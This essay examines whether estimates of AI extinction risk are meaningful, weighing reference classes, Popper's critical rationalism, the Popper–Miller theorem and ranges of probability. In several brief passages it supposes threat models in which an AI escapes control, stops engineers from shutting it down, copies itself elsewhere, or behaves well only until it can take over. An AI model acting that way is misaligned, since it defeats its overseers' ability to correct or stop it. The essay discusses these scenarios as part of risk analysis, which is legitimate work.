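In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reject frequentism as a definition of probability but still think that a number needs comparable cases or a tested theory behind it. They largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities. They object that nobody has produced a well-founded one for AI extinction, though they allow that this could change. They reissued the piece in autumn 2026 because they thought the newer estimates were no more rigorous.

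They also don't object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the LEAP survey, and both accepted a 96% forecast on the platform Metaculus that AI would match humans on certain graduate exams before 2040, though they doubted that one can learn much about AI's effects from exam results. But they oppose using extinction estimates in public policy, where they think a government must be able to justify its numbers to the people it restricts.

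Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic by *induction*, counting similar past cases, or by *deduction*, calculating from a model that both forecaster and sceptic trust. A forecaster who can do neither has to ask the sceptic to trust their judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on ordinary questions can't show that this judgement is reliable for an event this rare.

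They argue that an inductive estimate is better the more closely the process behind the past cases resembles the process behind the new one. Coin tosses resemble each other almost perfectly. For car accidents, they suggest, an insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which past data it uses, which the insurer can tolerate. Human extinction from AI is at the opposite end of the scale from coin tosses. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold spread.

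Their example of deduction comes from Sherlock Holmes, who announces before a stakeout that he has exactly a two-thirds chance of catching his man. Holmes has deduced that the thief is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel and doesn't know which one contains it. Everything else about the thief's behaviour is predictable, so Holmes can calculate the odds without any record of similar thefts. Outside fiction, people rarely have such a complete model of what someone will do.

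### Why asteroids are different

A risk can sometimes be estimated without a reference class of past extinctions. No human has seen an asteroid impact large enough to threaten civilisation, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates of that risk because astronomers can combine induction with deduction.

The inductive part uses thousands of small impacts to work out how frequency falls as energy rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an impact of at least a certain energy happens once a year, and that each tenfold increase in energy makes impacts eight times rarer. An impact a million times as energetic is six such steps away, so it should happen about once in 8⁶ (262,000) years, which is a risk of about 0.04% per century. The deductive part uses physics and data from nuclear tests to calculate how much energy an impact would need to cause a global catastrophe by raising enough dust to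 darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

The extrapolation can still go wrong, because a small error in the factor multiplies over six steps. The large impact would come once in a million years if each step made impacts ten times rarer instead of eight, and once in 47,000 years if each step made them six times rarer. But further observations can reduce the uncertainty about the factor, and small and large rocks obey the same laws of motion.

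Counting minor AI failures and extrapolating to extinction would work only if the large failure were an enlarged version of the small ones. The worry is that losing control would be a different kind of failure. Engineers can switch off and repair a system that makes an ordinary mistake, but a system that had escaped control could prevent them from doing so, and the record of past repairs would no longer be a guide. Existing deductive models don't provide a reliable estimate either. Some researchers have estimated when AI will reach human-level ability by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much shakier than the asteroid physics. It also doesn't address whether people would lose control.

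A reader commenting on their essay pointed out another difference between asteroid risk and AI risk. Asteroids arrive whatever people do, so astronomers can state the risk that would exist if nobody tried to deflect one. AI risk exists only because of human activity, and companies try to make their systems controllable anyway because customers want products that follow instructions, so it is unclear what "the risk if nobody does anything about it" would mean for AI.

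### The classes people have proposed

Forecasters have still suggested several reference classes for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss three in a few lines, but the numbers each would give are worth examining.

The first class is species extinctions. If a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, its extinction risk is roughly 0.01% per century. But someone who expects AI to surpass humans would choose a narrower class, such as large animals that encountered humans for the first time. Most of the largest land animals in Australia and the Americas died out after people arrived, although researchers dispute how much people contributed. This narrower class suggests a risk above 50%. Whether it is the right class depends on whether AI will be to humans what humans were to those animals, which is the point in dispute.

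Past economic transformations are a second candidate. The agricultural and industrial revolutions changed nearly everything about how people lived, and humanity survived both. But two cases are very few. Even if each revolution had carried a 78% risk of extinction, humanity would have had about a 5% chance of surviving both. The record is also biased, because no one would be alive to read it if humanity had gone extinct.

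Industrial accidents that kill many people offer far more cases, and they may be informative about some AI disasters, such as one caused by a faulty system running a chemical plant. They are a worse guide to extinction, because an AI system might copy itself to other sites or work against the people trying to shut it down, which a leaking plant can't do.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that none of these classes provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. This is slightly too strong, because the fate of animals that met humans is some reason to think that a more capable rival can be dangerous. But it doesn't give us a rate, and anyone who derives a 50% estimate from it has already assumed most of what they wanted to show.

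### Tetlock's and Hickman's replies

Philip Tetlock, who studied forecasters for 20 years and helped to organise the XPT, has argued that events which look unique usually aren't. He pointed out that a Greek exit from the eurozone, which no country had left by 2015, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced conversion of currency, and all of those had happened before. He makes a similar case for the collapse of the Soviet Union. Narayanan and Kapoor, who quote him, reply that even these events are far less unusual than extinction by AI.

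Tetlock's method might still work on parts of the problem. Suppose a catastrophe required four familiar kinds of failure, such as a company ignoring a warning or a regulator acting too late, and then one unfamiliar step in which AI takes control. If we estimated from past cases that each familiar failure had a 50% chance of happening, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 6%. The total risk could then be no more than about 6%, whatever the probability of the last step. This method gives no lower limit, and the upper limit doesn't hold if a catastrophe could happen in some other way.

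Hickman, replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, points to nuclear war, another risk that governments have to think about without a good reference class. She cites James Acton, who compared forecasting the use of nuclear weapons today to forecasting a modern American presidential election using only the elections held before 1804. Acton thinks people should try anyway, partly because they learn which events would raise or lower the risk.

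Her best evidence is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus put the probability of an invasion before 2023 at 34%. By 28 January it was 45%, and on 11 February it jumped to 70%. Russia invaded on 24 February. Over the same weeks, news outlets ran headlines as definite as "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Nobody had a well-defined class of comparable invasions, but the percentages would have informed a reader better than that headline.

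The example is evidence against any rule that a forecast without a clean reference class is worthless, but it is weaker support for a p(doom). Russia had already seized Crimea in 2014, so forecasters had at least one close precedent, and they could watch troops gathering at the border. One correct forecast also can't show that 70% was better than 60% or 90%. Hickman suggests that we will learn which of the rival comparisons for AI, such as search engines and nuclear weapons, is better by seeing how well their supporters predict AI's progress. That could discredit someone who keeps underestimating what AI can do, but two people might predict every advance correctly and still disagree about whether humans will remain in control.

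Hickman also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor make a forecast themselves when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. A lack of comparable cases counts against low estimates as well as high ones. Yann LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust also lacks a reference class. The absence of a past AI catastrophe is weak evidence that one is unlikely, because the technology is unprecedented.

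Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate part of this. They say they examine only the reasons for thinking estimates are too high because people use high estimates to justify restrictions, and whoever proposes a restriction should have to justify it. That may be a sound rule for governments, but it only determines who has to produce evidence, not how large the risk is. Anyone who rejects Hubinger's 10% for lack of comparable cases must also reject the reassuring estimate of 0.01% per century based on mammal species.

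## The critical rationalist case: arguments count, degrees of belief do not

A frequentist who rejects Hubinger's 10% would accept a figure if someone found enough comparable cases. Popper thought more cases would not help. He agreed with David Hume that observed cases never prove a general conclusion, and he also denied that they make it probable. Critical rationalists think people learn by criticising guesses, so they ask people who fear AI for their arguments and give little weight to their percentages.

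### Content and probability

Popper measured the *content* of a claim by how much it rules out. "It will rain somewhere in Britain next year" rules out almost nothing and is almost certainly true. "It will rain in Leeds between two and three o'clock next Tuesday" rules out far more and is much less probable. Adding detail to a claim can never make it more probable, because the vaguer claim is true whenever the detailed one is.

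Scientists want theories with a lot of content because those explain more and are easier to refute. Popper concluded that "we do not aim at high probability". The statisticians Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) quote this remark with approval in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* and give an example from experiments. The hypothesis that a treated group and an untreated group have exactly the same expected outcome is precise and testable, but analysts often give it a probability of zero whatever the data. The alternative, that the groups differ somehow, can have a high probability but is too vague to test severely.

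Stories about AI show the same trade-off. "AI will kill everyone with an engineered virus in 2034" is less probable than "AI will kill everyone by 2036". But the first is easier to examine, because a virologist could point to steps that wouldn't work.

Popper went further and held that a universal law has a probability of zero before any evidence. *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020) traces this claim to an appendix of his 1959 book. One way to reach this result is to suppose that each new raven independently has a 99% chance of being black. The chance that 1,000 ravens are all black is then about 0.004%, and for an endless series it is zero. Bayes' rule can't raise a credence of zero, however many black ravens we see. But treating the ravens as independent assumes that we learn nothing about the rest by seeing some of them, which is the point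 in dispute. The probability axioms also allow a positive starting credence in the law.

Popper judged theories by their *corroboration* rather than their probability, meaning how severely they had been tested and how well they had stood up. Einstein's general theory of relativity implied that the sun would bend starlight by twice as much as a calculation from Newton's physics suggested. British astronomers measured the bending during the eclipse of 1919 and found roughly Einstein's figure. The prediction could easily have failed, so its success strongly corroborated the theory. Popper insisted that corroboration is a record of past tests and not a forecast of future success. That leaves it unclear why an engineer should rely on a well-corroborated theory when building a bridge.

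Popper used a die to argue that no probability could measure how well evidence supports a claim. Learning that a throw came up even raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3 and lowers the probability of "not a six" from 5/6 to 2/3. The evidence supports a six, yet "not a six" remains twice as probable. Popper thought it self-contradictory to call "not a six" the better confirmed of the two. *Problems with Popper* (2012) cites this reasoning as a sign that he misunderstood elementary probability. Bayesians can avoid the contradiction by distinguishing how probable a claim is from how much the evidence has raised its probability.

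### Evidence that fits two theories equally well

Another of Popper's arguments, which he called "shattering", concerns theories that imply the same evidence. Masrani (2021), in *Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction*, restates it using two theories about swans. One is that all swans are white, and the other is that all swans are violet except in Austria, where they are white. Both imply that every swan in Austria is white.

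Suppose someone starts with a credence of 20% in the first theory and 1% in the second, and thinks there is a 25% chance that the Austrian swans will all turn out to be white. If they do, Bayes' rule multiplies both credences by four, to 80% and 4%. The first theory is still 20 times as probable as the second.

Masrani, a machine-learning researcher, concludes that the probability calculus can't discover general laws. The swan example supports only the weaker claim that evidence can't distinguish between theories that predict it equally well. Popper's method has the same limit, since white swans in Austria refute neither theory. Under either method, seeing a swan in Hungary would settle the matter. Even without that observation, a critical rationalist rejects the violet-swan theory because nothing explains the exception for Austria, and a Bayesian can give it a low prior for much the same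 reason.

The argument is more troubling when the decisive observation would come too late. Suppose one theory is that an AI system shares its makers' aims, and another is that it will behave well only until it can take over. Both predict good behaviour today, so no amount of it changes the ratio of their probabilities. The proof doesn't apply to evidence that one theory predicts more strongly than the other, such as the auditors' discovery of hidden abilities in the earlier example.

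### The Popper–Miller theorem

Popper and Miller (1983) offered a more general result in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*. *Induction* here means learning from evidence about something the evidence doesn't logically imply. Bayesians often measure how much evidence e supports a hypothesis h by how much it raises h's probability, P(h|e) − P(h), where P(h|e) is the probability of h given e. Popper and Miller accepted this measure and tried to show that none of the increase comes from induction.

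Popper and Miller split the hypothesis h into two claims, "h or e" and "h or not-e", where e is the evidence. Together the claims imply h, because the second requires h if e is true and the first requires h if e is false. Since "h or e" follows logically from e, Popper and Miller took "h or not-e" to be the part of h that goes beyond the evidence.

The hypothesis h is equivalent to two claims taken together, "h or e" and "h or not-e". At least one of them must be true, so the probability that both are true equals the sum of their probabilities minus 1. This holds before and after someone learns e, so the support e gives h is the sum of the support it gives each claim.

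Learning e makes "h or e" certain, so its support is

1 − P(h or e),

which is never negative. The claim "h or not-e" is false only when e is true and h is false, so its probability beforehand is 1 − P(e)(1 − P(h|e)). After someone learns e, its probability is P(h|e). The change is

P(h|e) − 1 + P(e)(1 − P(h|e)) = −(1 − P(h|e))(1 − P(e)).

Neither bracket can be negative, so the evidence never supports "h or not-e".

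For example, let h be the hypothesis that a ten-sided die numbered 1 to 10 shows a 2, and let e be the evidence that it shows an even number. Then P(h) = 0.1, P(e) = 0.5 and P(h|e) = 0.2, so e supports h by 0.1. "2 or even" means the same as "even", so e raises its probability from 0.5 to 1. "2 or odd" covers six of the ten faces, and e lowers its probability from 0.6 to 0.2. The gain of 0.5 and the loss of 0.4 add up to the 0.1 increase in the probability of h.

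Popper and Miller called the theorem "completely devastating" to the inductive interpretation of probability. The philosophers and statisticians who replied, including Richard Jeffrey, I. J. Good and Michael Redhead, disputed what the theorem means, though nobody disputes the algebra.

Most of them deny that "h or not-e" is the part of h that goes beyond e. Howson and Franklin reported in 1994 that philosophers had almost uniformly rejected this step, according to Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction*. The die shows why, because the claim "2 or 4" follows from h and goes beyond e, since an even number could be 6. But it doesn't follow from "2 or odd", which allows a 7. It follows only from the two parts together, so Popper and Miller's division leaves it out of the part supposed to go beyond e. Yet learning that the number is even raises the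 probability of "2 or 4" from 0.2 to 0.4.

Popper and Miller accepted that such cases exist. They answered that the evidence and the claim it supports always share some logical consequence. For example, "even" and "2 or 4" both imply that the number isn't odd. Intellectual Mathematics replies that this is true, but that it is a different, elementary theorem that doesn't defend the disputed step.

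Ellery Eells questions the other half of the split in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability* (1988). He argues that evidence can support something it implies without the support being purely logical. Logical implication is all or nothing, but the gain of 0.5 for "even" depends on how probable an even number was beforehand. Eells constructs two cases in which "h or not-e" loses the same 0.2. The evidence raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.6 in one case and lowers it from 0.7 to 0.6 in the other. The logical relations are the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference.

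*The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022) argues that the theorem restates a known oddity about support. Evidence can make a claim more probable while making something that follows from it less probable. For example, learning that a fair die landed on an even number raises the probability of "2" from 1/6 to 1/3 but lowers the probability of "2 or odd" from 2/3 to 1/3. This is a fair criticism of treating an increase in probability as a measure of support, but the oddity disappears when we look at the probabilities themselves, because "2 or odd" is never less probable than "2".

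Even if Popper and Miller were right about induction, p(doom) figures could still be useful. By their own calculation, the probability of rolling a 2 doubles, and a gambler who ignored that would turn down good bets. They dispute why the probability increases, but the gambler doesn't need to know the reason.

### Theories and events

Popper's arguments about content and universal laws are also about theories, while Hubinger forecast an event. A physicist has reason to prefer a bold theory to a safe one, but a lorry driver who asks whether a bridge will hold wants the right answer, even if it's unsurprising. The argument for a probability of zero applies to laws that cover endless cases, and human extinction by 2036 isn't such a law. Popper himself gave single events objective probabilities in his theory of propensities.

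Critical rationalists can reply that a forecast of something unprecedented depends on theories. Suppose one theory is that any AI much more capable than humans will seek control, which would make the risk of extinction 90%. On a rival theory, AI remains a tool and the risk is 1%. Someone who is unsure which theory is true and reports a total risk of about 10% has given the first theory a probability of about 10%, since 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 1% = 9.9%. If theories have no probabilities, this person cannot calculate the total.

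In *Probabilities Without Measurements*, a letter to a critic named Mauricio, Masrani adds that averaging explanations doesn't produce a better one, just as physicists would gain nothing from a weighted average of quantum mechanics and general relativity. Mauricio had objected that it seems reckless to ignore the second-best explanation if it implies a serious danger that people could reduce. Masrani answers that explanations have no overall ranking, so there is no second best.

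He is right that an average of two theories isn't a theory, but people often have to act before they know which theory is true. A doctor who can't tell whether a patient's infection is bacterial or viral doesn't believe in an illness halfway between them. She may still prescribe antibiotics at once, even if she thinks a virus is the better explanation, because waiting could be fatal if the infection is bacterial.

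### Can anyone predict future knowledge?

Popper's most direct challenge to AI forecasting is in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. He argues that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because anyone who could fully describe a future discovery would already have made it. For example, an engineer in 1900 who could have specified how a transistor works would have invented it. He concludes that nobody can predict the course of history.

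Popper still allowed predictions of what will happen under stated conditions, and Christiano's conditional warning about superintelligence has this form. The argument is a problem for the further prediction that people will build superintelligence without improving alignment first.

The physicist David Deutsch developed Popper's point in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) by distinguishing prediction from prophecy. A prediction follows from a good explanation, as an eclipse forecast does, while a prophecy claims to know what nobody can know yet. Deutsch criticised the astronomer Martin Rees for giving civilisation a 50% chance of surviving the twenty-first century. Someone playing Russian roulette knows the possible outcomes and can calculate their probabilities, but Deutsch argued that the future of civilisation depends on ideas nobody has had yet, so we don't know the possible outcomes.

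Masrani makes the same objection to the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that unaligned AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Masrani argues that to give a probability, Ord would have to spread it over a set of events that nobody can list. In a later letter, *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani limits the objection to events that depend on future knowledge. It doesn't apply to astronomers' forecasts of Halley's comet, which will presumably return whatever people learn.

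Mauricio accepts Popper's argument about definite predictions but not Masrani's extension of it. In *Human Decision Making*, he replies that people can still make useful probabilistic forecasts from what they do know. Chess supports his reply, because a club player can predict with confidence that a strong chess program will win without being able to predict its moves. Anyone who could predict the moves would play as well as the program. Forecasting an outcome therefore doesn't always require forecasting the ideas that lead to it. People also don't have to list future inventions to see that AI either will or won't have killed everyone by 2100.

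Unlike Ord, the chess player has a record of past games to rely on. So the example shows that a probability for AI catastrophe is possible in principle, but not that 10% is a good one.

Popper's argument is more damaging to extreme estimates than to moderate ones. Yampolskiy's 99.99% leaves only a one in 10,000 chance that any discovery will prevent the disaster, including discoveries nobody has imagined. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million must be almost certain that no discovery will make AI far more dangerous. Someone who says 10% assumes much less about future discoveries.

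### Masrani and Chugg on made-up numbers

Masrani and Ben Chugg host a podcast that draws heavily on Popper and Deutsch. In Doom Debates' *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?* (2024), they debated Liron Shapira, a software engineer who fears that AI will cause human extinction. When Shapira asked for their p(doom), neither gave a number. Chugg, then a PhD student in statistics and machine learning, said his would change from day to day and he wouldn't defend it or bet on it. Masrani declined even to say whether the chance of human extinction within a century was above one in a million.

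Critical rationalists object most strongly to comparing guesses about AI with measured risks, such as asteroid impacts. Ord's book lists an asteroid catastrophe at about one in a million and an AI catastrophe at one in ten, and puts the total from all causes at one in six. More than half of that total comes from a judgement about AI, and almost none from the well-studied risk of asteroids. Masrani argues in the transcript of *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?* that "probability" means two different things here and that people shouldn't use one word for both. Labelling the figures that came from counting would answer part of this complaint.

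Masrani had earlier parodied another of Ord's estimates. Ord began from the overall expert view that AI has something like a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within the coming century. Masrani imagines replying that he is an expert too, and that the chance is only 0.00001%. A heckler then says the chance is over three orders of magnitude greater than one half. Masrani uses the parody to argue that anybody can defend any number this way, and that nobody learns anything from the exchange.

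The parody works against a bare appeal to authority, but it overlooks some of the limits on which estimates people can defend. The heckler's figure is above 50,000%, and a probability can't exceed 100%. The 0.00001% is coherent, but its holder would have to assign very low probabilities to the steps leading to such an AI, and would lose credibility each time one of them happened. Ord's estimate was also about what AI will be able to do, so later events can count for or against it.

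Masrani has used Bayesian methods in his own machine-learning research and thinks they are better than frequentist methods in many ways, as long as real or simulated data constrain the numbers. Without data, he argues, a number measures only how confident the speaker feels.

Bayesians answer that anyone whose beliefs break the rules of probability is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. In *The Credence Assumption*, Masrani replies that this assumes beliefs come with numbers. He traces the assumption to Cox's theorem, which shows that any measure of belief meeting three conditions must behave like a probability. The first condition is that a single real number represents each belief, and no law of nature requires anyone to accept that. He is right that the Dutch book argument shows only how numerical credences must fit together, not that people must have them.

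He does accept that beliefs vary in strength. In the debate he was willing to use a ten-point scale of the kind doctors use, as long as nobody called the result a probability. Shapira asked whether humanity's next hundred years felt like a solid bridge or a rickety one. Masrani said he didn't think the bridge would collapse, but agreed that he wouldn't have called it solid on the worst evening of the Cuban Missile Crisis. His confidence comes in degrees and falls when the danger grows, much as a Bayesian's credence does. His answer was also an unconditional forecast about the next century, the kind of forecast his argument from future knowledge was meant to rule out.

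Chugg offered a better reason for leaving numbers out. Suppose one analyst puts the risk of nuclear war at one in ten and another at one in fifty. They will ask each other why their estimates differ so much, and start discussing weapons, alliances and incentives. Chugg thinks that only this discussion is useful, and that a new number at the end adds nothing. But the analysts found out that they disagreed by comparing their numbers. If both had said "worryingly likely", they might never have had the discussion.

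Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* proposes replacing p(doom) with conjectures that experiments can refute. Researchers can predict that a certain kind of training will make AI systems deceptive, or that systems above some level of ability will resist correction, and then run the experiment. A p(doom) is too easy to adjust, because someone can swap one route to disaster for another and move from 5% to 7.5% without contradicting any observation. The proposal is good advice for research, but a government can't use it to decide how much to worry while the experiments are unfinished. Cosmos Institute accepts that individual results can't determine how to divide spending between AI safety and pandemic preparation.

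### Why superforecasters do well

Tetlock's superforecasters gave probabilities for political events that would happen at most once. They did better than chance and CIA forecasters who had classified information. This would be surprising if numbers without data expressed only feelings.

Masrani attributes superforecasters' success to their habit of looking for mistakes in their own thinking. Tim Minto, the best of them, made hundreds of updated forecasts without using Bayes' theorem. That fits Popper's account of learning, though a Bayesian can reply that Minto was approximating the theorem without writing it down.

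Masrani also argues that a track record is evidence about the forecaster and not about the future. In 2019 Scott Alexander made 37 predictions with 80% confidence, and 31 came true. Masrani thinks we could have learned the same thing about Alexander by giving him a few hundred pub quiz questions and asking how sure he was of each answer.

This is correct about calibration, but superforecasters are also good at telling events that will happen from events that won't. Someone who answered 50% to every question would be perfectly calibrated if half the answers were yes, but their forecasts would be useless. *Maximum Expected Utility as a Normative Ideal*, another of Mauricio's letters, similarly argues that even if a war has no objective probability, it either happens or doesn't, and good forecasters tend to give higher numbers to the events that happen. Mauricio concedes that recommending these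 numbers on the grounds that people who use them will "tend to" do better is circular, because "tend to" already contains an idea of probability.

The record is still weak support for a p(doom). Mauricio defended superforecasters, but he added a correction to *Human Decision Making* after he found Tetlock's warning that the accuracy of expert predictions fell towards chance about five years ahead. Hubinger's forecast covers ten years and Ord's covers a hundred.

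### Choosing without probabilities

Masrani proposes that people make decisions by inventing several options and an argument for each, instead of weighing outcomes by their probabilities. They then criticise the options, revise them and invent new ones, spending more time on more important decisions. They choose the option that best survives criticism, and if more than one survives, they keep going until only one is left.

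Masrani tests this on Alexander's story of a flying saucer about to land in the United States. Alexander argues that the president would put the military on alert but not the banana plantations, and that this choice implies a judgement about what the aliens are likely to do. Masrani replies that the president would reject the plantation idea because it wouldn't accomplish anything. But alerting the plantations would be pointless only if the aliens haven't come for bananas, so the president's criticism seems to rely on the kind of judgement of likelihood that Masrani wants to do without.

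His method looks stronger when the best option isn't yet on the list. When a friend asked Masrani whether to quit his job, Masrani asked whether the friend could go part-time, take leave or change whatever was making him unhappy. Comparing only the value of quitting with the value of staying would have left out these options.

Masrani also points out that an expected-value calculation can't begin until someone has chosen which options and consequences to include and what numbers to give them. If every such choice needed its own calculation, nobody could ever start. He accepts Mauricio's suggestion that evolution might have given people a starting point, and admits that his own method relies on a creative process that nobody understands.

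Deutsch rejects the idea that rational decisions come from weighing reasons. He appeals to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting rule can turn people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking while meeting a few reasonable conditions. Deutsch treats each consideration in a person's mind as a voter and infers that weighing them can't be rational. He thinks good decisions come from finding an explanation so much better than its rivals that nothing is left to weigh. But Arrow's theorem is about rankings that don't include how strongly each voter prefers one option to another. Numerical weights supply that information, so the theorem doesn't rule out using them.

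Rejecting probabilities doesn't commit anyone to ignoring AI risk. In the letter that contains the parody of Ord, Masrani wrote that he cared about unaligned AI and thought people needed to act. He had first decided to do nothing, but he thought Eliezer Yudkowsky, Alexander and others had successfully criticised that decision. By the 2024 debate he placed AI doom in the same category as the Rapture, though he still worried about autonomous weapons and asked Shapira to explain the full argument. People change their minds under any method, but if we know only that an idea once survived his criticism and later didn't, we can't tell how much his confidence in it fell.

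Masrani's instruction to keep going until one option is left is hard to follow when there is a deadline. Suppose a minister must decide by Friday whether to fund an asteroid survey or a team to audit AI companies. Both proposals have good arguments behind them, and nobody has refuted either. The obvious objection to the survey is that a large impact is much less likely than an AI disaster. But Masrani and Chugg reject that objection's comparison of a risk estimated by counting with one estimated by judgement.

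The minister could look for a third option, as Masrani advised his friend to do. Cosmos Institute notes that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one, and that they can fund several approaches at once and start with cheap, reversible steps. Splitting the money would avoid an all-or-nothing choice, but the minister would still have to decide how much each project gets.

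Masrani doesn't claim to have a formula for this. In *Closing thoughts (Vaden)*, he writes that he isn't very interested in whether critical rationalism is the best ideal of decision-making, and cares more that it works in practice and describes what people do. Mauricio came to accept it as a good way to approach decisions, often better than explicitly calculating expected values. He still thinks that the best choice is the one with the highest expected value, and that it can help to ask what probabilities a choice implies.

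## The case for ranges of probability instead of single numbers

Some philosophers and statisticians think a probability does not have to be a single number. On their view, someone with little evidence about AI can reasonably put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% to 20% and have no more exact opinion than that.

### Knight's uncertainty and Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight called measurable uncertainty "risk" and kept "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. An insurer who knows that 4% of drivers crash each year faces risk in Knight's sense, while someone forecasting extinction by AI faces uncertainty. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that AI also involves "radical uncertainty", in which people can't think of all the relevant events. A range helps less with radical uncertainty, because forecasters can't account for a route to disaster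 that nobody has imagined when they set either end of the range.

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices in which the difference seems to matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a version with an urn of 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each of four bets pays $90 if it wins.

| The bet wins if the marble is | Probability of winning | Expected value |
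|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | $30 |
| blue | 0 to 2/3 | $0 to $60 |
| red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $30 to $90 |
| blue or yellow | 2/3 | $60 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Both times they choose the bet whose odds they know. But no single set of probabilities can justify both choices. Someone who maximises expected value would prefer red to blue only if they thought red more probable. They would prefer "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" only if they thought blue more probable than red, because both of those bets win on yellow.

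A person who uses ranges can make both choices by comparing the worst expected values, since $30 is more than $0 and $60 is more than $30. That doesn't prove the choices are rational. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people are wary of the unknown odds because whoever offers a bet may have rigged it, and a Bayesian can model that suspicion with ordinary single probabilities.

### What "0.1% to 20%" asserts

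The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions, each of which gives an exact number to every claim the person has a view on. The set is like a committee whose members all have coherent credences, and the person believes only what every member agrees on.

Suppose the most optimistic member gives an AI catastrophe a probability of 0.1% and the most worried gives it 20%. Every member thinks a catastrophe is less probable than heads on a fair coin, so the person thinks so too. But the members disagree about whether it is more probable than rolling a double six (about 2.8%), so the person has no opinion on that. Someone with a single credence of 5% has to say that a catastrophe is more probable than a double six.

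The same difference affects betting. Someone who puts the probability of a (survivable) catastrophe at 5% would buy a ticket that pays $1 after the catastrophe for anything under 5 cents, and sell it for anything over 5 cents. Someone with a range of 0.1% to 20% would clearly want to buy only below a tenth of a cent and to sell only above 20 cents. Between those prices, their beliefs don't favour buying or selling.

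Levi distinguished this state from that of a forecaster who has an exact credence but struggles to say whether it is 4% or 6%. He had in mind someone who has examined the evidence carefully and concluded that it doesn't support an exact number. The philosopher Adam Elga rejects this view in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), but gives an example that shows its appeal. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to see why anyone should be 54% confident, rather than 18% or 91%, that the next object will be toothpaste.

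Exact probabilities for separate events can also lead to a range for their combined probability. Suppose a catastrophe requires an AI system to seek control and safeguards to fail, and someone assigns these events probabilities of 20% and 50%. If the events are independent, the probability of both is 10%. That probability rises to 20% if the safeguards fail whenever the system seeks control, and falls to zero if they fail only when the system doesn't seek control. Someone who doesn't know how the events are connected can say only that the risk is between 0% and 20%.

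Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that single numbers hide how much an expert doesn't know. He proposes estimating both Belief, which is the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, and Plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it from 1. For example, if you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because one side certainly has a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might all have stars too. Someone who went by the visible sides alone would put the probability at 1/3.

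In a study that Lohn discusses, a group worried about AI put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 25%. That could mean 25% certainty in extinction and 75% in survival. It could also mean 0.1% certainty in extinction, 0.3% in survival and 99.6% ignorance, because Lohn calculates a probability by leaving out the ignorance and dividing 0.1 by the remaining 0.4. Splitting the ignorance evenly between extinction and survival would be just as natural, and would turn the second set of figures into about 50%. So when ignorance is large, the single number depends heavily on how someone accounts for that ignorance.

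### Why the average doesn't settle it

A Bayesian can reply that people who are unsure which probability is right should weight each candidate and take the average. For example, someone who gives three quarters of the weight to 0.1% and one quarter to 20% ends up at about 5%. These weights are *second-order probabilities*, or probabilities of probabilities, and however widely they are spread, the average is always a single number.

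Defenders of ranges question where the weights in such an average come from. Equal weights on 0.1% and 20% would give about 10%, but if the evidence doesn't favour those weights over others, it doesn't favour 10% over other averages either. Averaging also removes the distinction in Ellsberg's urn between the known probability of red and the unknown probability of blue. If someone treats every mixture of blue and yellow as equally probable, blue's average probability is 1/3, the same as red's.

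The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024), in *[Draft] The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, shows how much an average can depend on the weights. In the example, a journalist asks a cosmologist for the probability that our universe is a simulation that its makers will shut down. The cosmologist says he has no idea, but under pressure he spreads his credence evenly over the 100 orders of magnitude between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 1, giving 1% to each. The median is 10⁻⁵⁰, but the average is 1 in 230, which the journalist prints as the cosmologist's prediction.

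About 90% of this average comes from the top 1% of the distribution. The average also depends on how many orders of magnitude the cosmologist included. If he had spread his credence evenly over only ten, it would have been 1 in 23. A Bayesian can fairly answer that he chose a bad distribution and should have put much less weight at the top. But he chose it to express ignorance, and he had no basis for choosing better weights.

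### Can evidence bring the estimates together?

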